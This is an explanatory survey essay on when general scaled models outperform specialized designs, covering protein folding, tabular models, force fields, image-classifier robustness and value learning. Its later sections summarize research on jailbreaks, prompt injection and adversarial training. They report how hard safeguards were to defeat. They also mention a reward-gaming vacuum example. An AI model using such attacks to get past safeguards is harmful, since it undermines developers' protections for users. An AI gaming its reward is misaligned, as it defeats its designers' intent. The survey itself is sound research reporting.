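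Jumper and colleagues credit these built-in assumptions with making the network learn far more efficiently from limited data. They left the network to learn some of the chemistry itself, and it builds hydrogen bonds well without any scoring rule for them. To get more training data, they used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures, then trained a new network on the confident predictions along with the experimental structures. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, a small run by the standards of language models.

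### ESMFold: a language model in place of the alignment

Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), mostly at Meta, trained a language model on protein sequences to see how much of this it could learn by itself. Their paper, *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, describes ESM-2, a family of models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. The models are trained to predict the 15% of amino acids hidden in each sequence, without any information about structure.

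The models learned about protein structure anyway, and larger models learned more. Lin and colleagues measured each model's *perplexity*, roughly the number of amino acids it is still choosing among at each hidden position. Perplexity is 20 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model, and it fell from 10.45 in the smallest model to 6.37 in the largest. They then trained a small equivariant network to turn the language model's internal activations into coordinates. With the largest model, this network scored 0.55 on proteins from the 2020 contest and 0.72 on another test set, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is the threshold for getting the overall fold right. The language models had therefore learned about structure as a by-product of training on sequences, but extracting that knowledge required examples of known structures.

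Lin and colleagues attached a bigger folding network to the language model to make predictions more accurate, and called the whole system ESMFold. Much of the folding network resembles AlphaFold 2, including a pair representation and an equivariant structure module. The language model mainly replaces the sequence alignment that AlphaFold 2 uses.

Dropping the alignment makes ESMFold much faster. It predicts the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in 14.2 seconds, about a sixth of the time AlphaFold 2's network needs on the same kind of chip, and is about 60 times faster on short proteins. It also skips the search for related sequences, which can take more than ten minutes. Lin and colleagues used 2,000 graphics processors to predict structures for more than 617 million proteins, mostly from microbes, in two weeks. Over a third of the predictions were high-confidence.

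ESMFold's accuracy depends on how well its language model, ESM-2, predicts the protein's sequence. On one contest protein, where ESM-2's perplexity was 4.4, ESMFold scored 0.98 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.97. On another, where the perplexity was 16.6, ESMFold scored 0.64 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.93.

Both approaches are less accurate on proteins with few known relatives. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. ESM-2's accuracy on proteins with many relatives in the training data reaches its best at fairly small model sizes, while its accuracy on those with few relatives keeps improving as the models grow. ESM-2 seems to store in its parameters much of the evolutionary evidence that AlphaFold 2 looks up for each prediction. A later model in the same line, Biohub's *ESMFold2 Fast*, can also predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and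 small molecules.

### What AlphaFold 3 dropped

DeepMind later removed a different part of AlphaFold 2, the structure module. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) wanted one model for proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions, and a representation made for amino acids was awkward for arbitrary molecules. They had also noticed that removing most of the structure module's complexity reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly.

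| Part | AlphaFold 2 | ESMFold | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of related sequences | central | none | reduced to a small early stage |
| Pair representation | yes | yes | yes |
| Equivariant structure module | yes | yes | no |

AlphaFold 3 produces coordinates with a *diffusion model*. In training, this model receives atom positions with random noise added and learns to restore the true ones. To predict a structure, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. It has no built-in equivariance and instead learns from molecules in random orientations. Removing small amounts of noise teaches it local chemistry, so the penalties for impossible structures also became unnecessary.

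Accuracy on single proteins improved, even though AlphaFold 3 has less geometry built in. Too much else changed at the same time to tell what the old structure module had contributed. The new design also caused the model to predict plausible compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. DeepMind greatly reduced this problem by adding predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, since the older model usually predicts long loose loops for such regions. The layers that process pairs stayed largely the same, and accuracy still suffers when related sequences are scarce.

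### TabPFN: meta-learning for tables

A hospital might have a table with a row for each patient and columns for age, blood pressure and whether the patient returned within a month. The task is to predict the last column for new patients. For about twenty years, the strongest methods were *gradient-boosted decision trees*, which build many small sets of yes-or-no rules, each set correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost and CatBoost are two popular versions.

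Neural networks had trouble with tabular data, partly because different tables have little in common. A word means roughly the same thing in most documents, but a 7 could be a dose in one table and a number of bedrooms in another. Tables are also often small. On OpenML, a popular website for sharing them, 76% have fewer than 10,000 rows.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, got around this by training a transformer called TabPFN on tables that they made up:

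1. A program draws a random causal graph, in which some quantities affect others through randomly chosen functions, such as small neural networks or decision trees.
2. Random noise passes through the graph to produce the rows of a table. The program picks some of the quantities as columns and one as the label to predict, and adds flaws such as missing values.
3. The program hides some of the labels, and the transformer learns to predict them from the rest of the table.
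4. The process repeats for about 100 million artificial tables.

A user gives TabPFN the labeled and unlabeled rows of a real table together, and it predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its parameters. This is in-context learning, but unlike GPT-3, TabPFN was explicitly trained to do it, as were the few-shot image models trained on episodes.

It also fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning almost by construction, because the program that generates the tables determines how probable each kind of task is before the model receives any rows. The designers therefore put most of their knowledge about tables into that program. They also built some of it into the network, where each cell exchanges information first with the other cells in its row and then with those in its column, so the order of the rows and columns shouldn't matter.

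Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the results so that the best method on each dataset scored 1 and the worst scored 0.

| Method | Predicting a category | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.822 | 0.875 |
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| TabPFN, tuned | 0.952 | 0.968 |

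The default version took 2.8 seconds on average to predict categories, and it beat every individual method that had up to four hours of tuning. It also beat AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many methods and scored 0.914. The rescaling exaggerates the differences, because a small gap in accuracy can span most of the scale when the methods perform similarly.

Hollmann and colleagues expected CatBoost and similar methods to do better than TabPFN on larger tables. TabPFN was also slow when a user wanted one prediction at a time. With 10,000 rows of training data, it took 0.2 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost.

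### TabPFN in 2026

The size limits have since moved a long way. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a September report from the company that develops the model, lists them by version:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 (the 2025 results above) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 or 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 or 11 million |
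| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 or 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN-v2 and TabPFN-2.5 raised the row limit a hundredfold with networks less than half the size of the first version's, so at that stage better design mattered more than size. On TabArena, a standard benchmark, TabPFN-3.5 leads the current AutoGluon by 130 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two out of three comparisons. Every method in the top ten is either a pretrained table model or an automated system like AutoGluon.

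These benchmarks mostly use training and test rows from the same source. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested models on data where the two differ, such as records from a new hospital or a later year. According to Prior Labs' summary, even the best pretrained table models fell behind carefully tuned conventional ones on these data and on very large tables. In Prior Labs' own tests, TabPFN-3.5 closed the gap on tables with up to 100,000 rows, but tuned conventional neural networks still lead on the full set of large, grouped and time-ordered data. The company's procedure for grouped data also differed slightly from the benchmark's.

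Reports from outside the company are mixed. TabPFN took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost in *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, a 2026 study of materials such as explosives. In medicine, older methods did just as well, according to *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026).

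### Rezaee's review of 186 papers

TabPFN's competitors include language models that take each table row as a sentence. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace architectures designed for tables, graphs, time series, protein structures and five other kinds of data.

The review separates four abilities that people tend to treat as one. A graph (a network of points and links) is a good example, because renaming the points shouldn't change the answer to a question about the links.

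- *Describing* structure means being able to state this rule, which language models do easily.
- *Preserving* it means that the text given to the model still contains the information about the links.
- *Computing* with it means that the model's answers really do stay the same when the names change.
- *Learning* it means acquiring that behavior from a realistic amount of data and compute.

In one study that Rezaee cites, changing only how the text described a graph shifted accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Rezaee treats this as a failure to preserve structure, but it is clearer evidence of a failure to compute, since the model can handle one description better than another even when both list every link.

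Rezaee finds no case in which a language model matched a specialized system and also passed a direct test of whether it used the relevant structure. Apparent ties often had another explanation. Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, seemed to beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 points, but later work found test data in its training set. A version of its base model trained to follow instructions, but not on tables, reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average classification accuracy. In other cases, the language model wrote or selected a program, and a conventional method made the predictions. Language models do have an advantage when a table has only a few labeled rows, because they can draw on general knowledge, but decision trees overtake them as the number of labeled rows grows.

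The most direct evidence comes from time series, where the task is to predict future values such as electricity use. Tan and colleagues took three well-known forecasters built around language models and removed or replaced the language model. On thirteen datasets, the reduced versions did better in most comparisons and needed up to a thousand times less computing time. Replacing the pretrained parameters with random ones did not make the forecasts worse. Shuffling the input values hardly changed the predictions, although order is essential to a time series. The language model wasn't contributing in these three systems, but that doesn't rule out better ways of using one.

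The review's conclusions call for some caution because Rezaee screened the papers alone, agreement with an independent rater was only moderate, and direct tests of structure exist for just three of the nine kinds of data. The summary chart still has "No" for whether language models can compute with structure in tables and code, where "unknown" would be more accurate. The review's standard is also strict, because it does not count what a language model's tools do. Someone who just wants good predictions may not care whether they came from the language model or from XGBoost. The distinction matters more to the people who develop XGBoost, since a general model that relies on their work has not made it obsolete.

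### Whether built-in symmetry keeps its advantage

Many specialized architectures build in a symmetry. On a common reading of Sutton's argument, this gives a head start that larger models eventually make up. Researchers have tested the idea on force fields, which are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. If a rotation $R$ turns a molecule $x$, its energy $E$ stays the same and the forces $F$ turn with it:

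$$E(Rx) = E(x), \qquad F(Rx) = R\,F(x)$$

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on a dataset of 34 million molecular structures. For each kind, they fitted the error as a power law in compute, $L = F_c\,C^{-\gamma}$. A larger exponent $\gamma$ means extra compute reduces the error faster, and halving the error takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times the compute.

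| Network | Built-in geometry | $\gamma$ | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | none | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | directions | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 6 times |

Because the exponents differ, the plain network needs a growing multiple of the compute to match the network with built-in symmetry as the networks scale up. If the exponents were equal, a fixed multiple would be enough. Training the plain network on rotated copies of the molecules, or penalizing it for inconsistent answers, did not improve its exponent.

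It is less clear that symmetry is responsible. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. Richer geometric features seem to account for much of the difference, and giving eSEN more detailed ones raised its exponent further. The experiments were also fairly small, using models that fit on a single graphics processor. The plain network was a basic one because ordinary transformers were unstable in training.

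Earlier evidence also favored symmetry, though less strongly. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary and equivariant transformers on modeling interacting rigid objects. With enough passes through rotated data, the ordinary transformers became as data-efficient as the equivariant ones, but the equivariant ones did better at every compute budget tested.

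An improved network without built-in rotational symmetry can outperform symmetric models. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a transformer-based force field of this kind on large datasets. It could be both faster and more accurate, though it often needed more passes through the data. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, a 2025 paper, also reports that a general-purpose transformer can work if its training objective encourages it to learn the symmetry.

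Bigi and colleagues explain why rotations are a good candidate for learning. They estimate how many altered copies of an example a network would need if its predictions can change noticeably over 0.1 ångströms. For atoms up to 4 ångströms from the center, covering all the rotations takes about

$$\frac{4\pi \times 4^2}{0.1^2} \approx 20{,}000$$

copies. A large dataset supplies many of these for free, because similar groups of atoms appear in it at different angles. The order in which the atoms are listed shouldn't matter either, but 30 neighboring atoms have $30!$ possible orders, about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$. No dataset could cover those, so the network has that symmetry built in. When a user needs the rotations to be nearly exact, averaging the predictions over several of them removes most of the remaining error.

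These findings don't necessarily conflict. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured how quickly a basic network improves, and a better network may improve faster. At the sizes people now use, a force field evidently doesn't need built-in rotational symmetry to be competitive.

### What these domains have in common

For both protein structure and tables, the relevant data are scarce and mostly absent from ordinary text. Experimental structures number in the hundreds of thousands at most, and a company's sales records may not resemble any other company's. General methods have done better where suitable data are plentiful. ESM-2 was trained on tens of millions of protein sequences. Rezaee's strongest example of a language-style model replacing a specialized design is MoLFormer, which was trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters and beat networks designed for molecular graphs on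 several tasks. Smaller models of the same type had trouble recognizing rings and branches.

Exact symmetries, another common feature, reduce how much a network has to learn from those scarce data. The force-field results suggest that this advantage can shrink when the dataset is large and the symmetry is fairly easy to sample.

Simulation helped with tabular data because a program can generate millions of tables with little computation. Quantum calculations are slower, but they have still produced tens of millions of training examples for force fields. But simulating the physics of protein folding takes too much computation even for proteins of moderate size, so AlphaFold 2's developers had to rely on evolutionary records and the network's own predictions for additional data.

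## Image classifiers: natural distribution shift and adversarial attack

In 2015 researchers announced that a neural network had outperformed people on the ImageNet test, in which the task is to choose the right label for a photograph from 1,000 options. Such networks still made simple mistakes on images from other sources. Two safety-related research programs tried to fix this, one working on natural distribution shift and the other on adversarial attacks. General models trained on larger and more varied data later helped a great deal with distribution shift and much less with adversarial attacks.

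The program that benefited deals with *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A network trained on photographs of bananas may not recognize a pencil sketch of one. The other program deals with *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. An attacker can change the pixels of a horse photograph so slightly that people still see a horse, but the classifier labels it "truck".

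### Effective robustness

A new classifier that scores higher than an old one on sketches may be better at handling sketches in particular, or it may just be a better classifier overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

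To separate the two effects, they fitted a curve $\beta$ to ordinary ImageNet models. The curve predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the standard one. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is whatever it achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

ImageNetV2 is a good example of a shifted test. Researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set with new photographs, following the original procedure closely. People do about equally well on both versions, but most ImageNet models lose about 12 points, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. A network that scores 75% on the original should therefore get about 63% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points, and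 if it gets 63%, its effective robustness is zero. (The real curve is not a flat 12 points, because the drop shrinks as networks become more accurate.)

### Purpose-built methods in 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these, 86 used a method designed for robustness, such as training on attacked or specially distorted images, or changing the architecture. These methods had improved robustness to artificial changes such as noise, blur and simulated fog, but little of the improvement carried over to new photographs. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

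There were some exceptions. Networks trained on attacked images gave more consistent answers across neighboring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video test. But this training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they still scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted test, on average, than comparable networks without it. The targeted methods did better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. One network trained with a combination of image distortions had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there, and one trained on attacked images had 22.7.

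More training data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and its gains were small and uneven. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on 300 million Google images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, slightly worse than no benefit. Taori and colleagues concluded that even 1,000 times more data was far from closing the gaps, and that robustness on real data would probably require new algorithmic ideas.

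### CLIP and the source of its robustness

Less than a year later, OpenAI's CLIP closed much of the gap. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns images into embeddings, and another does the same for text. Training with a *contrastive* loss pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because CLIP needs no labeled examples of the task.

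*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural distribution shift by up to 75%. Its accuracy was about 6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. CLIP's developers mainly wanted a model that could perform many visual tasks, so the robustness was largely incidental.

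The 2020 forecast was reasonable given the models available, because almost all of them had been trained on ImageNet at some stage, including most of those with extra data. Fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but it slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted tests and removed nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness. Earlier models may also have had some effective robustness and lost it in the last step of training.

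CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness, relying on earlier studies for the number of images:

| Possible cause | Test | Gain in effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | random subsets of the same training set | none |
| Captions during training | 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with their original Flickr text or with class labels | none |
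| Wording of the class descriptions | over a hundred variants, some with random words | none beyond what a less accurate model would show |
| Contrastive loss | several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | little or none |
| Source of the images | a broad collection of Flickr photographs in place of ImageNet | large |

They also built a classifier that used almost no language. It learned its features from 15 million Flickr photographs without using their captions, and got its labels from a simple search for class names in those captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

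Captions therefore helped indirectly, by letting developers gather hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them. The variety of the images mattered more than the number, since models trained on random subsets of one dataset have about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of it. Collecting images at web scale happened to be a cheap way to get that variety.

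### Sketches in the training data

A network trained on varied data might recognize a sketch of a banana because it has learned what bananas are in general, or because its training data included sketches of bananas. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first examined the role of near-copies of the test images. They took LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and removed those that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet training image did. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images did only slightly worse on the corresponding tests.

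That still left millions of other drawings and paintings in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed these as well (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labeled 19,000 web images by hand, used most of them to train a classifier that separates natural images from artistic *renditions*, and kept 57 million images that were almost certainly natural. A CLIP model trained only on these scored 39.7% on natural test images but 17.8% on renditions. A model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION scored 37.0% on natural images and 39.6% on renditions. Smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, gave similar results.

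Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalizing to new kinds of images. That seems mostly right for sketches and paintings, though their models trained only on natural images did learn something useful, and those that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to catch up. On shifts between sets of photographs, such as ImageNetV2, the natural-only model kept CLIP's usual effective robustness, so the result for renditions doesn't account for all of CLIP's gains.

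CLIP's developers had already acknowledged that the model does not solve the problem of generalizing to unfamiliar data. They wrote that CLIP "tries to circumvent the problem" in the hope that all data will resemble something in its training set. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because its training data contained almost nothing like them. A very simple classifier working on raw pixels scores higher.

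The distinction matters little to someone sorting a catalog of drawings, but it matters a lot to a hospital with a new type of scanner, because images like the hospital's may be rare on the web. Consistent with this, networks that did very well on everyday objects had weak few-shot results on chest X-rays.

### The attacker's search

An adversarial attack is an optimization problem. Given an image $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible:

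$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single color value, and a common choice is $\epsilon = 8/255$, so no value moves by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on images as they come. *Adversarial training* puts the attacker's problem inside the average:

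$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The "max" in this formula is the main reason ordinary scaling did not remove the weakness. More data and larger networks make a classifier better on typical images, but an attacker needs only one misclassified image near the original. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 color values. Even if each value could only go up or down by exactly 8, there would be $2^{3072}$ altered versions, a number with 925 digits. If the classifier got all but one in a billion of them right, a test with random changes would almost certainly find no errors, but there would still be an enormous number for an attacker to search for.

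Developers can also prepare a model for sketches by collecting examples, but they can't do the same for attacks, because an attacker can search for new ones once the model exists. ImageNet-A, by contrast, is a fixed set of photographs that one older network misclassified, and it became much easier for models as their general accuracy rose.

When a study reports that size helps against "attacks", it therefore matters which attacks it tested. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in an image model's parameters lowered the attack success rate by about 13 points. But that average includes random changes, geometric masks and the artistic images of ImageNet-R, and most of these tests don't search for inputs that fool the particular model. The result is consistent with CLIP's success on natural shift, but it is weak evidence about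 deliberate attacks.

### How far adversarial training has come

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2020 robustness study, said of the field in a 2024 talk, "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues quote the line with apparent sympathy in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

Progress on adversarial robustness has been slow even on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes on which ordinary accuracy is close to 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the best accuracy under attack from 71% to 74%. They trained their network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ operations. Much of the computation in this kind of training goes into searching for attacks. With a common ten-step search,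 each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted scaling laws for adversarial training, which predict that accuracy under attack will rise slowly and level off near 90%. From a small study with people, they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images is also about 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the tiny picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so perfect accuracy is the wrong goal for this test. Those cases do not explain the gap between 74% and 90%.

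Scale does improve robustness to attack when combined with adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues cite a network with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples. It reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks with perturbations bounded by 4/255, more than 10 points above earlier work. General growth in compute made this targeted method more effective, although scaling without it had done little to improve robustness.

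A harder limitation is that the defender has to choose which changes the "max" covers. Training a network against small pixel changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand a rotated image or a sticker. The choice is even harder with text, because nobody can list in advance every way to word a request. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

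### Larger language models

Attacks on language models include *jailbreaks*, which get a model to break its developer's safety rules, and *prompt injections*, which hide instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models resist attacks better. The experiments used two families of models, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, and mostly gave them simple classification tasks so that even the small models would do well without an attack.

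Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. In judging movie reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the 12-billion-parameter one. But one model family became easier to attack in spam detection when its size increased fiftyfold. Larger models were steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training those models had already received.

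Later studies have found similarly mixed results:

- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that grades other models' answers. The middle size, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better as size increased.
- *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Going from the smallest to the largest cut the return on each unit of the attacker's computation by a factor of 19.7 for an expensive attack, but only 2.6 for a cheap one.
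- *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyzed a large public competition to break AI agents. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable overall, but there were so many departures from the trend that the study found little or no consistent relation.

*Risk Under Pressure* distinguishes attacks that require many resources from those that require few, which matters in practice because an attacker will usually start with an attack that requires few.

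### Whether attackers gain faster

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each example took more to process.

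They then measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding on 2% of inputs as the defender spends more. For a model of fixed size, the relation is roughly

$$\text{attack compute} \propto (\text{defense compute})^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who doubled the budget would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%. The attacker gains when both sides double their spending. But larger models shifted the whole relation in the defender's favor. If that trend continued, a large enough model would cost more to attack than to defend, though this extrapolates from classifiers far smaller than today's leading systems.

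*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyzed the same data to estimate how much defense compute a model of size $N$ needs to hold one fixed attack on the spam task below 10%. The amount grew as $N^{0.60}$, so a tenfold larger model needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute in this family grows in proportion to $N$, so defense compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. The estimate may be somewhat too favorable to large models, since the smaller ones went through more rounds of training with a different schedule.

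These results are compatible, because Canale holds the attack fixed while Howe and colleagues let the attacker use more compute. Neither result is very reassuring about unfamiliar attacks. After adversarial training against a weak attack, the strong attack still succeeded at least 15% of the time at every model size. Larger models adapted better when attackers put their text in a slightly different position in the prompt, but no model's defense carried over reliably when the position was very different.

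### More reasoning at run time

Reasoning models offer another way to use compute for defense. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI had o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering, without adversarial training for the tests. In one set of tasks, the model was given an arithmetic problem and told to ignore an accompanying passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker's success rate often fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also makes the models better at ordinary tasks, whereas earlier defenses often made models worse at them.

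More reasoning helped much less consistently when the rules were unclear. Attackers requesting harmful content could often find a wording for which an answer was not clearly a violation, and more reasoning didn't close these loopholes. Reasoning for longer helps a model apply a rule, but people still have to write rules that cover such requests.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust if attackers can't access the intermediate steps, but consistently makes them less robust if attackers can. This is a serious restriction, because anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning.

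The benefit of extra reasoning may also depend on earlier targeted work. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training, and attributes this to how closely the attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. In the public competition on AI agents, where human attackers tried whatever they liked, turning on reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally, and longer reasoning did almost nothing for o3-mini. In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, who worked on the o1 experiments, still listed adversarial robustness among the problems the field had "not fully solved".

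### Safeguards on deployed models

Companies have nevertheless made their models much harder to break. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates leading models. The time its testers needed to defeat some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though they still succeeded against every system they tried. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection varies across companies.

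Scores on general capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$), and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering investment. The differences between topics support that. Testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. General ability can hardly explain that gap, which most likely exists because developers put much more work into blocking biological misuse.

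## Human values: specified by hand, inferred from behavior, and found in language models

A chatbot can refuse a harmful request only if it can recognize the harm. Developers now largely take that ability for granted, but in the 2010s safety researchers did not know how machines would acquire it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an overview of the field from early 2026, describes a 2019 debate between prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun about whether AI would ever understand human values.

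The worry came from the expectation that advanced AI would learn mainly through reinforcement learning. To make a powerful system of this kind safe, its designers would need a reward function that could score any outcome and rank outcomes as people would. They could try to write this function by hand or have a machine learn it. Language models later provided something like it, though nobody had planned this, and safety researchers still disagree about how much of the original problem that solved.

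### Writing the function down

In one textbook example, designers reward a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning up dirt, and its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave another example. Someone wishes for their mother to get far away from the center of a burning building, and the wish comes true when an explosion throws her out. Adding "alive" to the wish doesn't help much, since she could survive with terrible burns. The list of conditions keeps growing because people care about many things at once and leave most of them unstated.

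In *The Value Learning Problem*, written at MIRI, Soares imagines a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer. He warns that it will do what its program specifies, which may be a poor match for what its designers intended. He considers having the system learn values from labeled examples. Nobody can write a rule that captures human values or one that picks out photographs of cats, but a network can learn to recognize the photographs.

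### Inferring values from behavior

Researchers can also infer values from what people do. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the problem of recovering a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain the behavior, so nobody has to put their values into words. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, finding good behavior for a given reward.

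But many rewards explain the same behavior. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that an observer who knows how an agent's choices depend on its reward can sometimes work out that reward by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments.

With people, the observer doesn't know that. People procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how badly they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behavior. Suppose someone always picks coffee over tea. Two of the possible explanations are

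$$R(\text{coffee}) = 1,\quad R(\text{tea}) = 0,\quad p = \text{pick the highest}$$
$$R(\text{coffee}) = -1,\quad R(\text{tea}) = 0,\quad p = \text{pick the lowest}$$

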